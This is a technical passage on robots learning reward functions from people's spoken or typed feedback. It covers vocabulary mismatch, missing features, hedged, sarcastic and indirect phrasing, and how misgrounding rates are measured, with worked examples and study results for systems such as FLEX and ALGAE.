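Asking people which features mattered only helps if the learner can match the answer to something on its list. Suppose the coffee robot's list contains the distances to the laptop, the table and the person. The owner's words can fail to match that list in three ways:

| Comment | Why it doesn't match | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
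| "Keep away from my notebook" | The list has this feature under another name | A synonym |
| "Keep away from electronics" | The list has only one of the things the word covers | A broader feature |
| "Keep the cup upright" | Nothing on the list measures the angle of the cup | A new feature |

Only the notebook comment is purely a vocabulary problem. Even a robot that knew what every word meant could not fully express the other two comments.

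Users' words and concepts often both differ from a system's. In *Natural command names and initial learning*, a study of text editors, typists who had never used a computer wrote instructions for correcting a text. Their words and their ideas of the editing operations both differed from those built into some editors of the time. Other typists then spent two hours learning simple editors, and natural command names made little difference. So people can pick up a program's vocabulary if they see it. But a robot's owner usually doesn't see the feature list, so the learner has to match the owner's words to its features.

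### How rarely two people choose the same word

In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas where computers were used. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A program that recognises only its designer's favourite word will therefore fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations.

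Their remedy was to give each object as many aliases as possible. Patrick Durusau, who writes about indexing, quotes their estimate that rich lists of aliases can raise success rates three- to fivefold. But if the success rate starts at 10%, even a fivefold increase leaves half of the requests unrecognised.

Word lists were enough for Sumers and colleagues because a few synonyms for six everyday colours and shapes covered most of what a teacher might type, and no concept was missing. In a kitchen, people can care about many more objects, and about any property of those objects.

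Even in the game, one word missing from the list could make the learner misapply a comment or ignore it. Suppose a teacher types "fuchsia squares are bad", with a sentiment of −13, and the list lacks "fuchsia". If the learner matches only "squares", the target list f has a 1 for squares of all three colours. With the prior and noise used earlier, the regression then lowers each of their weights by 4.3. It should have lowered only the weight for fuchsia squares, by 12.7. If no word matches, f contains only zeros and the comment changes no weights.

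Large language models can already recognize most synonyms, and they can also use the scene to work out what a user means. One of the non-expert drivers in the study by Abi Nader and colleagues said "coin" instead of "cone". GPT-4o had a description of the scene, which contained a cone but no coin, and the system correctly interpreted the word as "cone". No sensible synonym list would include "coin" for "cone", and that entry would cause errors in a game about collecting coins.

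This is a single anecdote, and using context this way could also mislead the system. Suppose a driver says "mind the cyclist" and the system has features for cones, cars and puddles but not cyclists. A model that looks for the closest available feature may well choose cars.

Other drivers used phrases like "move to the right lane", whose words are clear but don't directly match any feature. The feature list included how well the car kept to its lane, but apparently not which lane it was in. The system needs a new feature if the driver prefers the right lane for its own sake, but not if the driver only wants to get away from a cone on the left, because distance to the cone is already a feature. The system then falls back on the steering correction, which doesn't show which one the driver meant, because moving right changes both the lane and the distance to the cone. The researchers don't report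 how often people used such phrases or how often the system misread them.

### When no feature fits

A comment about a missing feature can harm the other weights, because many learners can't ignore it: their calculations don't include "none of these" as a possible answer. Suppose the robot assumes that its owner cares about exactly one of the three distances, and the owner says "keep the cup upright". The table below shows how the robot's beliefs change under Bayes' rule, first with only the three distances and then with "none of these" as a fourth possibility. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that "none of these" starts at 10% and each distance at 30%.

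| What the owner cares about | Chance of hearing this comment | Belief, three options | Belief, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.001 | 25% | 5% |
| Distance to table | 0.002 | 50% | 10% |
| Distance to person | 0.001 | 25% | 5% |
| None of these | 0.048 | – | 80% |

The comment fits all three distances very badly. But the beliefs have to add up to 100%, so the belief in the table rises from 33% to 50% just because it is the least bad fit. This forced assignment results in a substitution. A learner that uses a feature mask can avoid it by returning a mask of zeros, provided the language model detects that nothing fits.

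In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended their 2018 paper on the same problem and developed a way to detect such cases. They tested it on demonstrations and pushes, not on language. In one of their examples, the robot's only feature is the distance to the table, and a person pushes the arm to keep a mug upright. Each push also moves the mug up or down a little. An ordinary learner interprets this as feedback about the distance to the table, changes that feature's weight, and makes the arm oscillate.

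Their method estimates a number, β, for how well the robot's features explain what the person did. A value of 0 means that the person might as well have acted at random. For a push, the estimate compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed the features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (actual effort − least effort))

Effort is the square of the push's strength, k is the number of joints the person can move, and λ is a constant for how much people dislike effort. Take an arm with seven joints, λ = 1, and a mug that a push of strength 1 could have lowered by the observed distance (again with invented numbers):

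| Push | Actual effort | β |
|---|---|---|
| Almost straight down, strength 1.2 | 1.44 | 8.0 |
| Mostly a twist, strength 5 | 25 | 0.15 |

Someone who only wanted the mug lower would be unlikely to choose the twist. The researchers had already measured β for pushes whose purpose they knew, so the robot can convert its estimate of β into a probability that a known feature explains the push. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights.

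Twelve people then used the method on a real robot arm. In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. In those tasks, the robot's behaviour was significantly closer to the ideal with the method than without it (p = 0.001). When the robot had the right feature, the method made no significant difference. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding them. This makes sense, because ignoring a push protects the other weights but doesn't teach the robot to hold a mug upright.

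The method can fail if a known feature is correlated with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and after one of these the robot was highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced its confidence, but avoiding the laptop remained the leading explanation.

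The method can also reject a feature that does fit. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature favoured lowering it immediately. A single demonstration looked like a poor fit, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people move. A longer feature list also makes a missing feature harder to detect, because a flexible learner can fit almost any single input.

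### Adding the missing feature

A system that detects a gap in its list of features must still fill it. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ALGAE that tries to do this. The robot plans its best route under the current reward. GPT-4o compares this route with the person's demonstration, identifies the one feature most likely to explain the difference, and writes code to measure it. The robot then relearns its weights by inverse reinforcement learning and repeats the process if its route still differs too much from the demonstration. The original system uses no comments from the user.

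In a simulated coffee task where the laptop had moved since the demonstration, ALGAE scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 (the worst route) to 1 (the best). A version that asked the language model for all plausible features in advance, without showing it a demonstration, scored 0.54. These lists tended to include many irrelevant features. But ALGAE didn't always do better than the alternatives. When the relevant feature was the distance to a person who had moved, it scored 0.53, the same as a version in which the language model chose both the features and the weights.

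In the experiments, ALGAE also decided whether to keep adding features by comparing the two routes on the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. The results therefore show that a language model can often name a missing feature, but not that the system can detect when its list is complete. Because ALGAE only adds features, it can't remove an irrelevant one or broaden one that is too narrow.

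### Adding, generalising and masking

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a system that edits the list in all three ways in response to comments. GPT-4o carries out the operations in a fixed order:

- **Add:** The model decides whether the current features capture the comment. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code for it.
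- **Generalise:** The model works out the purpose of the comment and broadens any feature that the purpose applies to. For example, "laptop" may become "electronics".
- **Mask:** The model considers the features one at a time and removes those that the robot doesn't need.

This order lets the system broaden a new feature in the same round and judge the relevance of each feature in its final form. The question at the start of the Add step gives FLEX the "none of these" option that forced assignment lacks. This option helps only if the model answers the question correctly, and Add had the highest error rate of the three operations when the researchers tested them separately.

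None of the operations narrows a feature that is too broad. If FLEX has switched to "electronics" and the owner cares only about the laptop, FLEX would have to mask the broad feature and add a new one. That could take two comments, because Add comes before Mask and the model may classify the laptop as already covered by "electronics".

The experiments also simplified the choice of how far to broaden a feature, because the model could use only a short list of properties that the researchers gave each object. The stove's list was "stove", "heat source", "metal", "stationary" and "appliance". "Heat source" also covers the kettle, as intended, while "appliance" would wrongly include the fridge. In a real kitchen, the model would have to come up with the right category itself, which is much harder.

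### Seven ways for a feature list to be wrong

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hot appliances or dangerous terrain. The seven scenarios with the stove comment cover each combination of the three operations. In the scenario that needs all three, the robot starts with features for the goal and the fridge. It should add a feature for the stove, broaden that feature to heat sources, and mask the fridge feature.

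The experiment compared FLEX with three alternatives. The first was ALGAE, which here used the comment as well as the demonstrations. The second started with every feature the language model could generate and masked the irrelevant ones. The third used a single prompt to get a complete new feature list from the model. All of the methods then learned the weights from simulated expert demonstrations. The scores are averages over five random layouts, and the best possible score is 1.

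| Edits needed | ALGAE | Long list, then mask | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

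ALGAE and the masking method each did well when the list needed only the edit that method was built for, and much worse in most other cases. The single prompt was unpredictable. It nearly matched FLEX when the list needed both an addition and a removal, but had its lowest score when the list needed only an addition. These results all come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence about whether a current model would still need three separate steps.

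The scores measure the robot's behaviour, not the accuracy of its feature list. ALGAE can't remove the fridge feature, yet it scored 0.95 when that was the only edit needed, probably because the demonstrations taught it to give the fridge a weight near zero. FLEX's scores were nearly perfect, but if the errors from the separate tests were independent, it would get all three operations right only about 83% of the time. Some wrong edits presumably made no difference to the route.

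### Five corrections in a row

The researchers also tested whether errors build up over several comments, using a simulated robot arm. In the coffee version, the simulated user wants to protect all electronics but begins with a misleading request:

| Stage | Objects | Comment | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
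| 3 | Bowl and laptop, overlapping | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Laptop and phone, overlapping | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | Phone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Broaden the laptop to electronics |

The bowl feature does no obvious harm until stage 3. Suppose the robot has a weight of −1 on distance to the bowl and +1 on distance to the laptop. If the two objects are in the same place, the distances are equal and the terms cancel, so the robot no longer avoids carrying coffee over the laptop. In stage 4 the robot behaves correctly, but it avoids the phone only because the laptop is there. The missing feature becomes visible in stage 5, when the laptop is gone.

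Two similar sequences involved keeping a candle away from flammable objects and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. Averaged over all three sequences, FLEX learned the true reward after one or two comments and continued to do well at every stage, including the one with only a phone, so it had presumably broadened "laptop" to "electronics" well before the user mentioned the phone. The other methods got worse as comments accumulated, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant features that stayed on the list, earlier features that the methods failed to broaden, and overfitting to the latest scene.

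### Comments from real users

Twelve people, five with little or no experience of robots, then typed their own comments. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method, one for each of the three tasks, and gave five corrections per task. They watched the robot's current route and the desired route in simulation, partly because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically.

Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and for avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the masking method only for understanding (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

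The researchers later combined the participants' comments with expert demonstrations recorded on a physical arm. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence, while the other methods got worse. This is good evidence that FLEX can handle real users' wording, but it doesn't test the whole system in use, because the participants didn't provide the demonstrations and never corrected the physical robot. The researchers also note that all the tasks involved moving rigid objects slowly. With faster movements or soft materials, people may find it hard to put the relevant feature into words.

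A more serious limitation is that FLEX depends on the language model's common sense. The researchers say it handles widely shared preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones, and Peng and colleagues give a similar warning about ALGAE. The experiments hardly tested this, because the researchers assigned participants sensible preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. In the coffee sequence, the one odd request, "Go near the bowl", was a mistake that the system was supposed to forget. A user who did want the cup near the bowl, perhaps to catch drips, could have typed the same words.

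## Hedged, sarcastic and indirect phrasing

Even when every word in a comment matches a feature on the learner's list, the way the speaker puts it can mislead the learner. The owner of the coffee robot may soften a request ("maybe keep the cup away from the laptop"), say the opposite of what they mean ("great, more coffee for my laptop"), or state a fact and leave the request unsaid ("there's coffee on my keyboard"). Each kind of phrasing affects different parts of the update:

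| Phrasing | Feature | Sign | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Only if the doubt is about the cause | Unchanged | Smaller if the preference is weak | Lower if the speaker is unsure |
| Sarcasm | Sometimes moves | Usually flips | Often unclear | Lower unless tone or context gives it away |
| Indirect request | The words may not name it | Easy to misread | Often unclear | Lower for faint hints |

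No study appears to measure how hedging or sarcasm changes the features a reward learner picks. The weights below come from running such comments through the regression of Sumers and colleagues, so they show how errors could arise but not how common they are. The tests of people, language models and robots measure related skills.

### Three meanings of "maybe"

Speakers use hedges such as "I think" and "probably" to show how committed they are to a statement. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the meaning of hedges depends heavily on context. Someone who says "maybe keep the cup away from the laptop" may doubt that the laptop is in danger, be certain but polite, or care only a little.

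Suppose the sentence would have a sentiment of +13 without "maybe". If "maybe" is only polite, it should change nothing. If it expresses a weak preference, the sentiment should be smaller, say +4. If it expresses doubt, the sentiment should stay at +13 but with more noise, say a variance of 25 instead of the usual 0.5. As before, the laptop's weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25. The last column shows the weight after a later, unhedged comment, "I like the cup close to the laptop", with a sentiment of −5.

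| Reading of "maybe" | New laptop weight | Standard deviation | After the later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | +12.7 | 0.7 | +4.0 |
| Weak preference | +3.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Doubt | +6.5 | 3.5 | −4.6 |

All three updates concern the right feature, so choosing the wrong update is not misgrounding. The mistake still matters, because a robot that ignores a real doubt keeps avoiding the laptop after its owner has said the opposite. To represent doubt, the 2021 regression would need something like QuickLAP's confidence score instead of its fixed noise.

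A hedge does affect which feature the feedback points to when the speaker is unsure what caused the trouble, as in "I didn't like that, maybe because of the laptop". If there is a 60% chance that the laptop is the cause and a 40% chance that the table is, the average weights are 7.6 for the laptop and 5.1 for the table. A learner that ignores the "maybe" puts the full weight of 12.7 on the laptop, which is the wrong feature 40% of the time.

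The right way to read a hedge depends partly on the speaker's habits. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes models in which polite speakers trade accuracy against a social goal. Suppose strong and weak preferences are equally common, and two owners both hedge 80% of their weak ones. If the blunt owner hedges 10% of strong preferences, a hedged preference has an 11% chance of being strong (0.1 / 0.9). If the polite owner hedges 70% of them, the chance is 47% (0.7 / 1.5). That is close to the 50% chance before the hedge, so the learner gains almost no information from it.

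*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a fixed dictionary of hedges that gives each expression a range of confidence levels, as judged by several language models. A learner could convert these ranges into noise levels, but it would then treat a hedge from the blunt owner the same as one from the polite owner.

A learner can misread hedges as either politeness or doubt. Experts who reviewed a language model's politeness judgements for *T-FIX* (2025) found that it often gave too much credit to "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which did not always signal politeness. A learner with that bias would overlook real doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), by contrast, listeners treated hedges as doubt whether or not the doubt was justified. Adding a hedge to a partner's wrong turns cut acceptance from 59% to 34%, as intended. But when the system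 decided where to hedge, it also hedged 13 correct turns, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. A learner that discounts all hedged feedback would likewise lose good feedback from polite people.

### Sentiment from a word list

Sumers and colleagues used VADER, a sentiment tool built for social media, to score messages for their literal and pragmatic learners. VADER adds up the scores of individual words and scales the total, s, to between −1 and 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15). One of the real messages was "I think Yellow is bad". VADER scores "bad" at −2.5, which becomes −0.54 after scaling and −16 after the multiplication by 30. The whole message also received −16, so "I think" had no effect, as if it were only politeness. VADER does shrink the score for words like "slightly", but only a little, so "Yellow is slightly bad" would get −15.

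Ordinary words can also distort the score. "Top left would have been better" received +17, although "better" alone would give +13. The extra points match VADER's small positive score for "top", which here only names a corner.

The pragmatic learner counts a message with no scored word as approval (+15). This was sensible in the game, where teachers often typed just "pink circles" to mean that pink circles were good. It would be riskier at home, where a robot told "There's coffee on my keyboard" would conclude that its owner wants coffee there, because the remark contains no obvious word of praise or blame. The literal learner would score the same remark 0 and become almost certain that the owner doesn't mind.

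The neural learner, which uses no word list, failed on negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad". Sumers and colleagues had tried to keep it from learning a positive bias by discarding many successful games, which lowered the average score in the training data from 8.53 to 1.09. They give an example of the failure but don't report how often it occurs. Because the learner has no separate grounding step, we also can't tell whether the error lies in the sentiment or the target.

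The network also loses word order because it averages the representations of the words in a message. "Pink is good, not yellow" and "yellow is good, not pink" contain the same words, so the network must give both the same weights and will attach the praise in at least one of them to the wrong colour.

### When praise is sarcastic

Suppose a car keeps clear of a cone and stays in its lane but drives through a puddle, and the driver complains about the puddle by saying "lovely, right through the puddle". The table shows what the regression would learn from different readings of this comment if "lovely" has a sentiment of 18 and each of the three features has a value of 1 for this trip. The last two rows follow the 2021 program, which splits messages at commas and would process "lovely" and "right through the puddle" separately.

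| Reading | Driving through puddles | Keeping clear of cones | Staying in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the puddle | −17.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Complaint about the whole trip | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Praise for the whole trip | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Split, second part scored 0 (literal learner) | +0.2 | +8.8 | +8.8 |
| Split, second part scored +15 (pragmatic learner) | +14.7 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

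The second row shows why detecting sarcasm isn't enough. The sign is now right, but the learner still applies the rule for praise and criticism, which covers everything in the last attempt, and so it blames the driving that kept the car away from the cone. The pragmatic learner does worst on the puddle. It finds the right feature, gives it a large weight with the wrong sign, and would start to look for puddles. (The row leaves out that learner's extra step of lowering the weights of unmentioned features.)

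How often sarcasm moves the target is hard to say, but a study of tweets gives some idea. Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, collected 1,000 tweets whose writers had tagged them as ironic or sarcastic, and asked five people to restate each one as the writer meant it. A linguist then sorted 500 of the restatements by method, sometimes assigning more than one:

| How people restated the message | Share |
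|---|---|
| Replaced a word with its opposite ("love" → "hate") | 42.2% |
| Added a simple negation ("is great" → "is not great") | 28.4% |
| Also weakened the feeling ("love it" → "don't like it") | 23.2% |
| Inferred a different statement | 3.2% |

The first two methods keep the subject and reverse the verdict, which in a reward function means keeping the feature and flipping its sign. In one example from the 3.2%, a writer who had made 174 that month announced plans to buy a yacht. The reader interpreted this as "I am so poor", which is about income, so a learner that only flipped the sign would wrongly infer that the writer dislikes yachts.

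It is harder to tell how strong a sarcastic remark is than whether it is positive or negative. One tweet called some hunting pictures "so flattering". One reader wrote that they were "not flattering", and another that they were "so gross".

These figures probably understate the difficulty for a learner. The readers knew that every message was ironic, and they were restating whole sentences rather than choosing from a list of features. In 61% of the tweets, the text also left out half of the contrast. For example, "Driving in Detroit is fun" leaves out what is wrong with driving there. A robot that gets a sarcastic "nice driving" has to infer the complaint from the scene, as it does with "stay away".

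### Reasoning about sarcasm

The pragmatic listener described earlier, which infers meaning from the speaker's choice of these words over others, can't recognize sarcasm by itself. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²* that it gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal words rule out, so when someone says "the weather is amazing" in a blizzard, it infers that the speaker likes blizzards.

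Their solution is to treat the speaker's strategy, such as literal speech or irony, as one more unknown. The listener interprets the remark under each strategy and averages the results:

P(meaning) = Σ P(meaning | strategy) × P(strategy)

The probabilities also depend on the remark and the context. In the puddle example, if there is an 80% chance that the driver is being sarcastic, the average weight for driving through puddles is 0.8 × (−17.6) + 0.2 × 6.0 = −12.9, and the other two features get +1.2 each. The puddle weight is negative whenever the probability of sarcasm exceeds about 25%, because sincere praise would be spread over three features, while a sarcastic complaint applies only to driving through puddles.

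This model's interpretations of remarks about prices and the weather came close to people's. Driving feedback would be harder to interpret. Nearly everyone dislikes a blizzard, so praise for one is probably sarcastic. But a driver who enjoys splashing through puddles could say "lovely" sincerely. To recognise the word as sarcastic, the car must already know that its driver dislikes puddles, which is the preference it is trying to learn.

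Tone of voice, which a typed transcript loses, could help here. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) reports two exploratory studies, one of spoken feedback and one of people talking while they demonstrated Atari games. Both found that tone carries useful information about the task. The studies looked at tone in general, so they only indirectly support using it to detect sarcasm.

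Most published verdicts on how language models handle sarcasm are unfavourable, but they are getting old. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues give an example in which a teacher calls a pupil who has failed a test "really sharp". Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave a probability of 0.99 to the reading that the pupil is smart. *Sarc7* (2025) describes language models as generally poor at classifying sarcasm, and the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) concludes that making models larger does not guarantee that they understand it. *RAM-SD* (2026) calls language models the best available detectors, but notes that they are sensitive to the prompt and miss cultural nuances. Current models may do much better, but detection scores do not show whether a model also finds the right target.

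### Indirect requests

People often leave the request unsaid. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compared prompts from 2023 and 2025 and found that statements like "I need this song translated" were the most common kind of indirect request in both years, making up 51.3% of the total in 2023 and 47.6% in 2025.

Indirect phrasing misleads a reward learner that chooses its rule by the form of the message. "The stove needs to be on now" is an instruction for this moment, but it is phrased like a description of what the speaker values in general. If a robot stores it as a lasting positive weight on a lit stove, the feature and sign are right, but the robot will still assign a positive value to a lit stove after dinner.

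Fainter hints don't name the feature at all. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, distinguish three levels, with examples such as "Can you open the window?", "I wish we had some fresh air" and "The air feels stuffy". They showed eight models a picture and an indirect request, and had them choose the speaker's intention from four options. On the 45 English items, Gemini 3 was right 93% of the time and GPT-5.2 82%. The table gives the averages by level:

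| | Conventional request | Strong hint | Faint hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 80% | 85% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 93% | 100% | 70% |

When the models missed the context, they mostly mistook a request for a plain statement. A reward learner that did this would probably ignore the comment, which is an error of omission. The test was easier than real feedback because the right answer was always among the options. Even with pictures from unrelated items, Gemini 3 scored 80% and GPT-5.2 73%, so the models could get much of the answer from the words and options alone.

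Robots have more trouble. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reworded the instructions for simulated kitchen tasks in 4,092 ways and tested seven versions of robot models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Every task starts from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction.

| Way of asking | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
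| Original verb | "Turn on the stove" | 82.7% |
| Polite question | "Could you turn on the stove?" | 64.2% |
| Statement of need | "I need the stove turned on" | 58.6% |
| Request for permission | "May I have the stove turned on?" | 57.3% |
| Hint | "The stove is still off" | 48.4% |
| Question about the result | "Is the stove heating up?" | 48.1% |

The averages include requests that also changed the object's name, which lowered success more than indirect phrasing did. Using a simple synonym for the object lowered success by 20 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. In 80% to 96% of the failures, the arm's path was very different from that of any successful attempt, which suggests that the robot had misidentified the task, not just carried it out badly. The training instructions used only one name for each object, so these models had little chance to learn others. *IndustrialVLA-Bench*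 (2026) reports success rates from 51% to 82% for later models on the same benchmark.

A strong language model can repair part of the damage by rewording the request before the robot acts on it. In *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 watches the robot and turns "the stove needs to be on now" into "turn on the stove". The researchers tried this on 30 rewordings of each of three tasks from LIBERO-Para, which mixed indirect requests with synonyms and changes of sentence structure:

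| Robot model | Alone | With advice on movement only | With rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, trained to follow the advice | 51% | 57% | 73% (and advice) |
| Cosmos Policy | 76% | – | 90% |

The rewriting accounts for 16 points of the first robot's improvement, but the results don't show how much of that came from indirect requests. The figures are also task success rates, and none of the robots learned reward weights. A robot can understand a request and still fail because it drops the pan. A robot learning from its owner's remark could also turn on the stove as asked but infer the wrong reason for the request.

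## How the rate of wrong attachments is measured

The misgrounding rate is the share of comments for which the set of features the learner recovered (G) differs from the set the speaker intended (I). A robot's success rate at its tasks doesn't show how often this happens. To measure it, a researcher needs each comment's words, I and G. A learner with a feature mask supplies G directly, but I is harder to obtain because only the speaker knows it.

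### Finding out what the speaker meant

In most reward-learning experiments, researchers tell participants what to want. Sumers and colleagues gave each teacher one of 36 reward functions. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the 12 participants received preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Researchers therefore know the true reward, but they may not know what each comment means. For example, a teacher who types "pink is good" may mean all pink objects, or only the pink circles that the learner has just passed.

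People can also misunderstand the assignment. Some teachers in the 2021 game did, and the researchers kept their data. If such a teacher wrongly believes that yellow objects are valuable and says so, a learner that raises the weight for yellow has understood the comment but counts as wrong. Still, assigned preferences probably make errors look rarer than they are, because someone who has just read "avoid electronics" is likely to reuse those words.

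I is exact when the speakers are simulated. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a simulated person picked one feature, such as the height of a robot's arm, and then a sentence about it. But the language was artificial, since the sentences were GPT-3.5 variations on short phrases like "Move higher".

Researchers can also ask speakers what they meant. The questionnaire for the 12 participants included a question about which preferences they had tried to teach. One answer after five corrections can reveal that a participant misunderstood the assignment, but it doesn't show which feature they meant in each correction. Asking after every comment would show this, but people might name features more carefully than usual or make up a reason they didn't have when they spoke.

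The third option is to have outside annotators label the comments. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of annotator on German restaurant reviews. The task closely resembles grounding, because the annotator decides which of five categories (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) each sentence evaluates, and with what sentiment. The table shows how well annotators of the same kind agreed with each other.

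| Annotators | Agreement (F1, 100 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 87.2 |
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 |
| Students | 63.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, run five times | 97.2 |

The students' average is low partly because two of them labelled every category in every sentence, marking the unmentioned ones as neutral. Measured against such labels, a learner that correctly picked only "food" would seem to have omitted four features. The language model's high score mostly shows that the same model labels consistently when given the same prompt. Other models trained or prompted with its labels did about as well as those that used the students' labels, and usually slightly worse than those that used an expert's.

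Even the experts disagreed on some labels, so part of any learner's apparent error comes from the reference labels. Comments to a robot would be harder to label than reviews, because an annotator watching a recording can see what the robot did before the owner said "not near that", but not what the owner was worried about.

### Ten comments, two learners

In an invented example, a coffee robot's reward has four features: the distances to the laptop, the table and the person, and the angle of the mug. The robot's owner makes ten comments, and two learners interpret them.

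| Comment | Intended | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep away from the laptop" | laptop | laptop, table | laptop |
| "Not so close to my laptop" | laptop | laptop, table | laptop |
| "Mind the screen" | laptop | laptop, table | table |
| "Give me some room" | person | person, table | person |
| "You nearly hit me" | person | person, table | person |
| "Stay low over the table" | table | table | table |
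| "Hold the mug upright" | angle | angle, table | angle |
| "You're tipping it" | angle | angle, table | angle |
| "Keep off the laptop, and off me" | laptop, person | laptop, person, table | laptop |
| "Not near that" (the laptop) | laptop | person, table | person |

Exact-match accuracy is the share of comments for which G = I, so it equals 1 minus the misgrounding rate. The other measures count individual features, of which the owner intended 11 in total. Learner A found 10 of them and added 10 that the owner didn't intend. Learner B found 8 and added 2.

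- precision = found / (found + added)
- recall = found / (found + missed)
- F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + added + missed)

| Learner | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Marks all four features every time | 0 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Learner A has higher recall than learner B, but it attaches nine in ten comments to a wrong feature, compared with three in ten for learner B. Recall doesn't penalise marking extra features, so a learner can get a perfect score by marking every feature.

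Accuracy per yes-or-no decision is even more misleading. With ten comments and four features, learner A gets 11 of the 40 decisions wrong, for an accuracy of 73%. If the list contained 36 more features that learner A correctly ignored, its accuracy would rise to 97%, but it would still misground nine of the ten comments.

A confusion table shows which features the learner mixes up. This one covers learner A's interpretation of the nine comments with a single intended feature:

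| Intended | Laptop recovered | Table recovered | Person recovered | Angle recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (4 comments) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Table (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Angle (2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The table column is full in every row, so learner A has one systematic fault rather than nine separate ones. Changing one line of a prompt could probably fix it.

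Ten comments are also far too few to estimate the rate reliably. If learner B's three errors came from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its misgrounding rate would run from about 11% to 60%.

The published figures closest to an exact-match rate come from separate tests of FLEX's three editing operations. A trial counted as an error if GPT-4o made an unnecessary edit, left out a necessary one or chose the wrong feature. But the 105 trials consisted of only seven scenarios with 15 random layouts each, so they cover positions on a grid much better than the different ways people talk.

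### The 0.86 in the shape-collecting game

The 2021 study by Sumers and colleagues reports an F1 score of 0.86 for the classifier that identifies the form of a message. It gives no score for grounding, the next step, in which the program matches the words to a corner, colour or shape.

The score is also an average weighted toward the more common forms. Suppose 61 of 100 messages are praise or criticism, 33 are descriptions and 6 are "you should have" comments. A classifier that labeled all six "you should have" comments as praise or criticism and got everything else right would have F1 scores of 0.95, 1 and 0 for the three forms. Its weighted average would be 0.91, higher than the real classifier's, even though the program would attach every comment like "top left would have been better" to whatever the learner had just done.

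The learner's game score doesn't measure how often it attaches feedback to the wrong feature. When Sumers and colleagues gave the pragmatic learner only one form of feedback at a time, it scored 58.2 with descriptions and 31.7 with "you should have" comments. The learner may have misread more of the comments, but a comment that names a corner also conveys less about the value of pink circles than a description that says they are good.

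### When there is no mask to read

Some learners have no list of features. Yang and colleagues train one network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and another to turn each comment into a list of the same length, ψ. None of the numbers has a name. Training adjusts both networks so that, if a comment describes the change from trajectory A to trajectory B,

ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) > 0

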